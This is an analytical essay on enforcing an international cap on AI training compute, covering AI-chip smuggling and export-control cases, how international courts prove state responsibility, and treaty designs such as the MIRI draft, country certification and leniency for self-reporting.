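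The rule is based on ownership, not control, so a listed company could hold 49% of a firm's shares and most of its board seats without triggering it. The rule also doesn't cover companies in the United States, whoever owns them. An exporter that suspects a firm has listed owners but cannot work out their shares may need a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), so it has a reason to find out.

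The rule applied for about six weeks before the United States suspended it in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on its rare-earth exports. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless the government delays it again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns exporters that they must still investigate warning signs about a customer's owners during the suspension.

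The rule's history shows that controls imposed by a single country are vulnerable, because that country's government can trade them for something it wants more.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Two American firms with preferred status at Nvidia show what such a rule can miss. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, an investigation from late 2026, traced the firms' owners through company filings.

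RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Hong Kong-listed company based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of being incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The American government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

The second company, Aivres, makes servers. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, but changed its name after the United States put companies in the Inspur group on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list. A *New York Times* analysis of trade records, cited by CBS, found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years. Some of it went to Aolani, the company that leases chips to ByteDance in Malaysia, and some to Megaspeed,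 a cloud company based in Singapore.

Neither company hid its ownership well, since reporters could find it in public filings. Even if the affiliates rule had been in force, it would not have covered either buyer, because both are American companies. These purchases may all have been legal. The new remote access rule, which takes into account a customer's ultimate parent, comes closer to addressing the concern CBS raised.

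A chip seller's sales figures for a country depend on which customer address it records. Nvidia used to classify its sales by the customer's billing address. When it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters in November 2025, its figure for Chinese customers in 2024 rose by $7.9 billion. Some of those chips may never have gone to China, because a Chinese company can use them in a data centre abroad.

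CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (December 2026) reported that the Chinese government owned part of a Hong Kong company that Nvidia supplies in Southeast Asia. That stake alone would not make the company's purchases acts of the Chinese state.

### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Many AI chips are invoiced in Singapore, but few are used there. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites figures in which Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, while only 1% of the chips stayed there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the others went directly to their destinations without entering the country. Singaporean customs officers could not have inspected those chips, but the authorities could still have examined the companies that ordered them.

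By February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers were investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers. That month Singapore also charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about who would receive the servers. In June 2025 it let American officials inspect Megaspeed's site.

Wong says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. The fraud charges show how it can do this, since lying to a supplier breaks Singapore's own law regardless of American rules. If a treaty capped compute, a transit state that had joined it could not object that it was being asked to enforce another country's rule.

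Malaysia was slower to control the trade and had more to lose, since it has attracted almost $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of American AI chips. This let officials learn about chips leaving the country, but only if the exporter applied for a permit. In November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply.

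Both countries could fairly say in 2023 that no rule required them to watch for these chips. That became harder to say once American officials, journalists and the countries' own police identified particular companies. But the cases do not show that either government knew at the time about the shipments through its territory.

### What China and the United States did

China has never agreed to enforce American export controls, so it had no obligation to the United States to stop the imports. It probably could have noticed many of them, because large payments left Chinese banks and heavy servers passed through ports. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips as the government steered companies towards domestic ones. This suggests that China can look for such imports when it wants to, although checks at major ports would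 not catch every shipment.

There is little public evidence that the Chinese state directed the smuggling. American officials suspect that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, but the Department of Justice has reached no conclusion and China denies it. Mint's *Nvidia's China link revealed?* reports that American authorities have said they have no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Nvidia's founder. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

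The United States knew more than the other three governments but still took a long time to act in public. Periódico La Voz's *Estados Unidos endurece controles a la exportación de chips de IA* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, questioned Nvidia in May 2025 and barred it from supplying Megaspeed that June. They did not publicly blacklist Megaspeed until late 2026. They may have wanted to protect the investigation, but only Nvidia had been told about the restriction, so other suppliers had no public notice of it.

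In November 2026, the United States began to require licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Officials will decide each application separately and consider how well the destination enforces its own controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The applicant now has to name a final user and justify it to a licensing officer, a check that was missing in the Los Angeles case. A front company can lie in an application too, but officials can check its story before the chips leave.

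### What carries over to a compute cap

The US government sets its own export controls and can relax them overnight. On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026). The chips Hsu had smuggled included H200s. A party to a compute cap would not be as free to change the limit on its own.

A Chinese company that receives smuggled chips today has broken an American rule, and its own government may be pleased. If China joined a cap, a company there that wanted an unregistered cluster would also have to deceive Chinese officials or persuade them to ignore it. The front company would then need to be convincing in China, where the police can search its offices and question its staff.

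But the chips might never cross a border. An American developer could use an American shell company to buy 1,000 H100s and put them in an American warehouse. Export licences, customs records, the five-country rule and the affiliates rule would all be irrelevant, because nobody would have exported anything. To find the real buyer, the government would have to rely on the seller's questions, the bank's records and whatever ownership information it had chosen to collect itself.

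## How would a state's responsibility be proved, and what would follow?

A government that accuses another state of breaking a compute cap usually has to prove its case, although it can rarely demand records from that state or its companies.

### The burden and standard of proof

In international courts, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) allows exceptions to this rule, because the accused state may be better placed to establish certain facts. The court made one in *Diallo* (2010), when Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled a Guinean businessman without following proper procedures. Guinea could hardly prove that Congo's officials had not followed the procedures, but the officials would have had the paperwork if they had. By the same reasoning, a state accused of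 never inspecting its data centres should be able to produce inspection reports if it did inspect them.

If the accused state controls the evidence, the accuser can rely more on inference, as Britain did in *Corfu Channel*. But the court will not presume that a document would have supported one side merely because nobody can obtain it.

A more serious charge needs stronger proof. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia was responsible for genocide itself. It required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. Exceeding a compute cap is much less grave than genocide, so a court would probably accept weaker proof. It would still want stronger proof to find that a government had secretly ordered a violation than to find that its regulator had been careless.

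| | Attribution | Failure of due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the accuser must prove about the government | It instructed, directed or controlled the run | It knew or should have known, and did too little |
| Useful evidence | Orders, minutes and testimony from insiders | Warnings, inspection records, budgets and electricity data |
| Who has the evidence | Mostly the government and the company | Often regulators, utilities and the state that sent a warning |

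A failure of due diligence is usually easier to prove because less of the evidence is secret. An accuser can create some of it by sending State A a dated warning that names Firm F's warehouse. If State A then sends nobody to the warehouse, the accuser doesn't need to know what any minister said in private. It must still prove that the run took place and exceeded the cap.

### Secret evidence

Governments often know more than they can show a court. A recording of a minister telling Firm F's director to start the run would be excellent evidence of an instruction, but using it in court would reveal that a foreign agency was listening. The International Court of Justice lets each side see the evidence against it, so the accuser could not show the recording to the judges alone.

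A summary with the secrets removed would carry less weight. The International Court of Justice is cautious about material that a party prepared for the case or that comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to a state's admissions against its own interest. Governments also remember that the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Security Council in February 2003, and that investigators later found no stockpiles.

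An accused state may also withhold evidence that it considers secret. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain cited naval secrecy when it refused to hand over certain orders. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia blacked out parts of the minutes of a defence council. The judges did not treat either refusal as proof against the state, although Al-Khasawneh argued in his dissent that the redactions should have made it easier to draw inferences against Serbia. A government that classified its dealings with an AI company as a military secret could hope for similar treatment.

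One solution is to use intelligence only as a lead. The Yugoslavia tribunal's rules let governments give prosecutors confidential information to help them find evidence for open court. An intelligence agency could likewise tell inspectors which warehouse to visit, and the inspectors could testify about the chips they found there. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes that a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel assess sensitive tests of verification methods and publish its conclusions without revealing the methods. If both sides trusted such a panel, it could also examine intelligence about a violation.

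### What Uganda paid for failing to control others

Under the ILC Articles, a responsible state must stop a wrongful act that is still continuing and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it won't happen again. It must also make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

The war in Congo shows how a court may set the compensation a state owes for failing to control private actors. Ugandan troops operated unlawfully in eastern Congo from 1998 to 2003 and occupied the district of Ituri. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' abuses and for failing to prevent abuses by rebel groups and looting by private people in Ituri.

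The two governments could not agree on compensation, so the court set it. For Ituri, the court reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to pay for an injury unless it could show that its failures as the occupying power had not caused the injury. Outside Ituri, Uganda owed compensation for damage done by rebels it did not control only if its unlawful support for them was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of that damage.

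Congo asked for more than $11 billion from Uganda. On 9 February 2022 the court awarded $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Congo had claimed 180,000 civilian deaths, but the evidence suggested that Uganda was responsible for 10,000 to 15,000. Because many records were missing, the court awarded lump sums, so nobody can tell how much was for harm done by Uganda's own soldiers and how much was for harm done by people it had failed to restrain. The court rejected a $5.7 billion claim for damage to the wider economy because Congo had not shown a close enough link to Uganda's conduct.

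Uganda rejected the judgment (TRT World, *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*) but has mostly complied. In September 2026, Congo's justice ministry said Uganda had paid $260 million, equal to four of the five annual instalments (Radio Okapi, *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée*, 2026). The full award would have been enough to buy about 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

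Serbia paid no compensation for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre because the court could not conclude that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had acted. The court only declared that Serbia had broken the Genocide Convention. Uganda later relied on that decision, but the court replied that an occupying power is in a different position. A state whose regulator had ignored a covert training run would probably compare itself to Serbia. Its accusers could reply that it controls its own territory at least as fully as Uganda controlled Ituri, but the court has so far tied the reversed burden of proof to occupation.

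### Repairing the damage from a trained model

Compensation is a poor remedy for covert training, because an illegal model may not have harmed anyone by the time inspectors find it. Other states might recover some of the cost of investigating. In 2018 the court made Nicaragua pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for unlawful work on Costa Rican territory, including some of the cost of flights and satellite images used to monitor the site. States would find it much harder to claim for a rival's technological lead or an increased risk of disaster, since these are even less certain than the economic losses that Congo failed to prove. Compensation is also not meant to punish, so a state could pay for the proven injury and keep a model worth far more.

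If the training run is still going, cessation means stopping it. If the run has finished, the duty of cessation may not require anyone to delete the model. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a completed act does not remain a continuing breach just because its effects last, and if the treaty forbids only training, the model may be one of those effects. Other states could still demand deletion as restitution, which aims to restore the situation before the breach. But if State A's only breach was to ignore a warning on the tenth day, it could object that the model had already passed the cap on the third day, before the breach.

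State A could take several practical steps:

- **Shutdown:** Officials could confiscate the chips, though copies of the model might survive elsewhere.
- **Surrender:** An international custodian could take the model's parameters, also called its weights, and use them to recognise other copies. The custodian's own copy would then need protection from thieves.
- **Deletion:** Firm F could erase the weights, but other states would need some way to check that no copy remained.

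Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had developed from users' photos and confirm under oath that it had done so, which left the regulator relying largely on the company's word.

Inspectors can check an individual device more rigorously. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method in which an inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then checks that the device can return all of it. A device that passes has no room left for anything else, but the test proves nothing about other devices, including portable drives. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors could compare its remaining enriched uranium with its production records. Copying a model doesn't use up any material, so inspectors can't make a similar comparison.

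Nobody can fully verify that a model has been deleted unless they know where every copy went. In Daley's words, a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

### Who can complain, and what they can do

An illegal training run may not injure any particular state. Article 48 lets other states complain if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to. They can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it won't be repeated, and claim reparation on behalf of the injured state or others the obligation protects. In 2012 the International Court of Justice let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, because every party to the Convention against Torture has an interest in the others' compliance.

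If one party to a compute cap breached it, the others might all count as injured states and so not need Article 48. Article 42 treats all the other parties as injured if a breach radically changes their position, and the International Law Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example. This matters because injured states may take countermeasures, whereas Article 54 leaves open whether other states may.

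As the International Law Commission defines them, countermeasures are acts that would normally break an injured state's obligations to the state responsible for the breach. A state that refuses to export chips to a country with no legal right to them needs no such justification. It would need one to suspend a trade agreement that guaranteed the supply. Articles 49 to 53 set the main limits. A countermeasure must:

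- aim to make the responsible state comply, rather than punish it
- be reversible as far as possible
- avoid force and respect fundamental human rights
- be proportionate to the injury
- normally follow a demand to comply and an offer to negotiate, although urgent measures can come sooner
- end once the responsible state has complied

In 1978 an arbitration tribunal considered a dispute that began when France stopped the American airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by moving to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found the American response proportionate, although the two measures were not identical.

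Exceeding the cap as well would be a poor countermeasure to covert training, though it might be the most tempting response. It would also break a promise to the parties that had complied, and the resulting model would be hard to get rid of. Under the law of treaties, a party may instead be able to suspend a treaty if another party's serious breach has radically changed everyone's position.

States that take countermeasures do so at their own risk. If a court later finds that State A broke no obligation, the retaliation was unlawful.

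### Courts and the Security Council

An international court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. Congo could sue Uganda because both had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance. Its case against Rwanda, whose troops had also fought in Congo, failed because the court had no jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case, and China has no general acceptance in place. Either could still accept the court's jurisdiction in a treaty on AI training.

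Litigation is also slow. Congo sued Uganda in 1999 and won in 2005, but did not learn until 2022 how much it would receive. Even then, the winner may have to wait for its money. Albania did not settle its *Corfu Channel* debt to Britain until the 1990s.

A state can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the *Nicaragua* judgment. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members, so the Council would be least useful against the states whose companies were most able to exceed a cap.

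### Force and sabotage

The UN Charter permits a state to use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if other states fear what its owner may do with it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

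Some governments claim a right to attack armed groups in another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Mexico, Brazil and other countries have objected to such a broad reading of self-defence. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed the argument. In 2005 it declined to decide when a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, and it rejected Uganda's claim that its operations in Congo were self-defence.

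Even those who accept the argument would have trouble applying it to Firm F. State A may be plainly unwilling to stop the training, but the argument also requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. It might apply if Firm F were about to use its model for a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that threaten their survival. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would begin with espionage and could move on to secret tampering, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres, though they think such strikes are probably unnecessary. They argue that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force, and that fear of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections.

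A missile strike on a data centre would be a use of force, so it could not be a lawful countermeasure. Hacking that only slowed a training run might stay within the limits on countermeasures if the target state had already broken an obligation. But Hendrycks and colleagues would also allow sabotage of a project that broke no treaty. Destroying a model's weights could also exceed those limits, because the loss could be permanent. Giving notice would ruin a secret operation, although Britain has said since 2018 that a state does not always have to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion.

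Secret sabotage would also be hard to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which would provide cover for many cyberattacks. The target state might suspect a rival government of ordering the sabotage, but its proof would be no better than the rival's proof about the training run.

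## How could a treaty make ignorance no excuse?

States negotiating a compute cap could spare accusers from having to prove what a government ordered or knew. They could make responsibility depend instead on something easier to establish, such as whether a training run took place on a state's territory or whether the state kept a register of chips. Existing treaties offer models for this, and each leaves a government with different things to deny.

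### Three ways to write the promise

The strictest model is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Their compromise, Article VI, makes states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", even if a private company carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. On the usual reading, a company's breach of the treaty counts as its state's breach, so nobody has to prove that the state instructed the company, controlled it or knew what it was doing.

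In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket. The US communications regulator had refused permission a month earlier, fearing that the satellites were too small to track. The company later paid $900,000 to settle the case. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though its regulator had refused to approve them.

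The 1967 Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "national activities" or say which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a private company. If an AI treaty copied this wording, governments could blame one another for a training run that involved several countries. A treaty capping compute could avoid this by making both the company's home state and the state hosting the computers responsible. It would also require much more of governments than the space treaty did in 1967, because there were few private space companies then and, unlike a rocket launch, a training run could take place in an ordinary warehouse.

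The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on domestic law. Article VII requires each party to "prohibit natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to make those acts crimes, including when its citizens commit them abroad. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed about 20 people with sarin in 1994 and 1995, before the convention was in force, and Japan outlawed making sarin only after the attacks. Today a party without such a law would be in breach, but a party that had the law and enforced it would not automatically be responsible for a secret laboratory.

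A plain due diligence clause, such as a promise to "take all reasonable measures" against illegal training, leaves the most room for argument. The table applies the three models to Firm F's secret training run in State A.

| Model | What State A promises | What State A could still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | To answer for private activities as well as its own | That the run exceeded the cap, or that it was one of State A's "national activities" |
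| Chemical Weapons Convention | To outlaw the conduct and not to permit it in places it controls | That it permitted the run |
| Due diligence clause | To take reasonable measures | That it knew or should have known, or that it could have done more |

### What the MIRI draft asks of governments

Article I of the MIRI draft covers artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Each party "prohibits and prevents" its development within its borders and jurisdiction. A government can show it has prohibited something by producing a law, but on an ordinary reading it has not prevented something that happened. Scher and colleagues probably intended this strict meaning. They warn in their commentary that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, and they wrote "reasonable efforts" elsewhere, where they wanted only effort.

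Even if a treaty obliged states to "prevent" covert training, a court might still excuse a government that had tried and failed. The Genocide Convention also obliges states to "prevent" genocide, and in *Bosnian Genocide* the International Court of Justice treated that as an obligation of conduct, which requires states to make reasonable efforts but not to succeed. A government with a hidden training run on its soil would cite the ruling. The drafters could rule out this defence by adding that a party is responsible however hard it tried to prevent the training.

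Article IV, which sets the cap, uses a weaker verb. Each party agrees "to not permit" anyone in its jurisdiction to exceed the limits, and a government can argue that it does not permit what it does not know about. A definition in Article II may close this gap. Unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so Firm F's run would arguably fall under Article I, and State A would have had to prevent it. The draft gives no way to rebut this assumption, so the assumption would also apply to a company that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its FLOP.

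A party that discovers an illegal run must halt it and report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's proposed inspectorate. This would make tacit approval a clear breach. But the duty begins with discovery, so on its own it would give officials another reason not to look for illegal runs.

Other articles require each party to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Each party must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the inspectorate must approve the transfer. The register covers the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, but not their owners.

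The draft also bans some AI research, and forbids parties to fund, host, supervise or supply it. Scher and colleagues listed these activities so that each state would be responsible for its own part of a project divided among several countries. The article on large training runs has no such list. A state that hosted only the engineers might therefore argue that an oversized run, if it used permitted methods, took place in another country.

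The draft treaty requires each party to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes banned work, but it sets no minimum staff or budget for the agency. The United States and China could place their own auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft also protects whistleblowers, including officials, contractors and suppliers. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, offers them asylum, and makes it a breach of the treaty for a government to retaliate against them.

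If one party suspects another, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Inspectors can then demand access to a site within 24 hours. In those six days, 10,000 H100s could perform twice the computation the cap allows.

A larger weakness is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, because the treaty's Executive Council initially consists of those two countries and must approve each inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the convention's council votes to stop it.

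Under Article XII, State A's ignorance would hardly affect what happens to Firm F's warehouse, because nobody would first have to attribute the run to State A. The article allows "Protective Actions" against any "State or other actor" when there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. These actions can go as far as sabotage and military strikes, and the parties agree not to retaliate if the actions are measured and proportionate.

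However, the legal basis for a strike is weak. The article relies on self-defence, which requires an armed attack. A state can consent to a foreign operation on its territory, but it is doubtful that signing a treaty counts as consent to an air strike that the government opposes at the time. States outside the treaty would not have consented at all.

### Certifying countries

A treaty could also require checks on governments before anything goes wrong. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their laws and oversight met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

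The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar by rating how well countries supervise their airlines. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, no Mexican airline could add flights to the United States until September 2023, however safe that airline was.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement focused on exports. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspections. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because one to three companies dominate many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

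Under either scheme, a government without inspectors could lose access to trade even if no one found an illegal training run. It could not defend itself by saying it knew of no violations, because the complaint would be that it had no means of knowing.

Belfield argues that countries could not easily stockpile chips, since each generation soon becomes outdated. This is a good argument about companies that want to compete at the frontier, but it is weaker for a fixed cap, because old chips can still perform 10^24 operations.

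Belfield also acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could look like a club that decides who may have a powerful technology. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. The agency would then have no inspectors in one of the two countries that matter most, and its members might hesitate to punish the other, the United States. Trager and colleagues' import ban would be hard to enforce, because customs officers would struggle to tell which goods a company had made with the help of AI.

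The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the American and Chinese governments to control their own developers, and partly on public disclosure. In the discussion of the project's announcement, a critic quoted one of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, as wanting research ideas to be "totally transparent to the public". The critic preferred secrecy, with criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge and each country's officials constantly present in the other's laboratories. Either arrangement would make it harder for a government to plead ignorance of what its known laboratories were doing, because outsiders would know too. But another participant pointed out that if both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it.

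### Clauses that put facts on file

Licensing would prevent a government from saying that nobody was required to tell it about large training runs. Belfield compares advance approval for frontier training to the permission companies need to launch rockets. He expects the burden to be small, because only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. The burden would be larger under the MIRI draft, which requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach that level in about a week, which means that many university groups would have to apply.

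A licence requirement would help even if Firm F never applied, because other people could check for a licence. If the law required electricity suppliers and data-centre landlords to see one before serving a large cluster, Firm F would have to forge it or lie about what the building was for. A prosecutor could also charge the firm with training without a licence, and would not need to prove exactly how much computation it had used.

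A register of the ultimate owners of chips would fill the gap in the MIRI draft's register. It would help the home state notice that one of its companies controlled a cluster abroad, and let officials add up purchases by shell companies with the same owner. Owners would lose some commercial privacy, and a leaked list of sites could help thieves or saboteurs.

Front companies would lie to the register, as they already lie to sellers. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring sellers to trace the money before delivery and requiring someone to verify the owner before the transfer is approved. Payments from an unexplained third party, like those in the Janford case, would then delay delivery. These checks would not catch a respectable company that bought chips openly and later misused them.

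A treaty could set minimum funding for inspectors to prevent governments from choosing a weak regulator. An annual fee of $8,000 per cluster would pay for the 48 inspectors that State A needed in the earlier example. Even for the smallest registered cluster, whose chips cost about $500,000, the fee would be only 1.6% of that amount.

Governments dislike letting treaties set their budgets, and they often miss spending targets. NATO's members agreed in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of their economic output on defence within a decade, and more than a quarter were still below that level in 2024. A more serious problem is that a government can spend the money on inspectors without having them carry out inspections. The treaty should therefore also set a minimum number of unannounced visits and a deadline for following up tips. The United States has a staffing rule for nuclear power that places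 two resident inspectors at each commercial plant.

Protected reporting to an international body would stop a government from suppressing a tip. If the body had to pass the allegation on to the government, there would also be proof of when the government learned of it. The MIRI draft requires the inspectorate to share everything with the United States and China, but not to inform the country where the suspected run is taking place. That country's government could therefore truthfully say that it had heard nothing. Immediate notice could help a complicit government hide the evidence, so inspectors might wait to notify it until they arrive at the site.

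Such a system would need investigators to separate credible reports from malicious or mistaken ones, and it could expose trade secrets. The strongest objection is that it would encourage citizens to betray their country. Scher and colleagues left out payments to whistleblowers partly because people might see them as encouraging betrayal. A government could also call a report espionage, so the treaty would have to protect disclosures about illegal training even when the project was a state secret.

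### Presuming that a government knew

For large clusters, a treaty could reverse the *Corfu Channel* rule that a state's control of its territory does not prove it knew what happened there. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster above a stated size, they would presume that the host government had known about it unless the government showed otherwise.

The right threshold depends on what an attentive government could find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000. A threshold of 5,000 would be demanding but defensible, since that many H100s draw about seven megawatts. It would still leave a large gap, because a cluster just below the threshold could exceed 10^24 FLOP in six days. A company could also split a bigger cluster among several buildings, so the treaty would need to count chips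 that work together as one cluster, as the MIRI draft does.

The main burden would fall on governments, which would have to keep good records in case they needed to defend themselves. The strongest objection is that no government can prove that none of its officials knew. The treaty should therefore let a government rebut the presumption by showing what its regulator did. It might produce inspection reports, replies to tips and the false papers that deceived its customs officers. This would make the presumption a demand for evidence of diligence, which is less than strict responsibility but more than an accuser could obtain under *Corfu Channel*. Negotiators would also have to lower the threshold as chips became more efficient, because a cluster of the same capacity would use less power and be easier to hide.

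### Rewarding disclosure

Competition regulators offer leniency to companies that report their own cartels. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers almost €3 billion for colluding on prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. A treaty capping compute could similarly spare a government from sanctions if it promptly reported an illegal training run.

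In 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, and said the government had not known. The agency's board still expressed serious concern, but it noted South Korea's cooperation and did not refer the case to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who then ran the agency's inspections, later argued that the board should have formally found South Korea in breach.

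Leniency would remove much of a government's reason to conceal a covert training run it had discovered. But other states would have to give up some sanctions against a country where a violation had taken place. A government could also abuse the rule by letting a company finish its model, then pretending to discover the run the next day. To discourage this, the treaty could restrict leniency to reports made within 72 hours of the first credible evidence and before another state's warning. It could also require the government to hand over the model, the chips and the records.

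### Does strict responsibility punish honest states?

Under a clause modelled on the Outer Space Treaty, a government could do everything reasonable and still break the compute cap, and this would probably happen. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposal. Even 10,000 in one place could exceed the cap in three days. Some governments also cannot fully control armed criminals on their territory. A reader of the MIRI post asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from pursuing superintelligence, and its author conceded that the problem was non-trivial.

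Strict responsibility could also discourage honest reporting. Suppose a government finds an illegal run and expects sanctions costing $100 million if it reports the run. If it stays silent, assume other states have a 25% chance of finding out, which matches Epoch AI's assumption about the share of chip smuggling that had come to light. If the penalty is the same either way, silence has an expected cost of only $25 million. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the penalty for concealment rises above $400 million or the penalty after a report falls below $25 million. Strict responsibility might also encourage the deliberate ignorance it is meant to end, because a government could avoid the choice by hiring fewer inspectors and never finding the run.

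There is still a good case for strict responsibility. A government collects taxes from its AI industry and may gain a military advantage from it, while other countries bear much of the risk. It also knows its own companies and agencies better than any foreign judge does, so it can best judge which precautions would work. Strict responsibility also avoids years of argument about what officials knew.

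States have accepted such a rule for damage from space. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. But the convention requires compensation rather than punishment, and a government would almost certainly know that it had launched a satellite.

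Under a compute cap, a state hosting a hidden run could always be required to stop it, secure the chips, search for copies of the model and pay for the international investigation, even if the state had been careful. It would face sanctions only if it had ordered the run, neglected its duties or concealed what it found. These obligations would still give an honest government some reason to stay silent, but they would be limited, and a much heavier penalty for concealment could outweigh them. This seems better than punishing the state for every hidden run, because the treaty depends on governments to look for violations and report them.

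### Firm F under three treaties

Firm F's run on 10,000 unregistered H100s again passes the cap on the third day, and the two reports reach State A's regulator on the tenth day. The table compares a prompt response with a neglectful one under three of the designs.

| Treaty design | The regulator stops the run on day 12 and reports it immediately | The regulator files the reports, and foreign inspectors find the site later |
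|---|---|---|
| Space-treaty clause | State A has been in breach since day three | State A has been in breach since day three |
| Presumption above 5,000 H100-equivalents, with leniency | State A can rebut the presumption and avoid sanctions | State A faces full sanctions |
| Certification with chip controls | State A probably keeps its certificate | State A probably loses its certificate and its chip imports |

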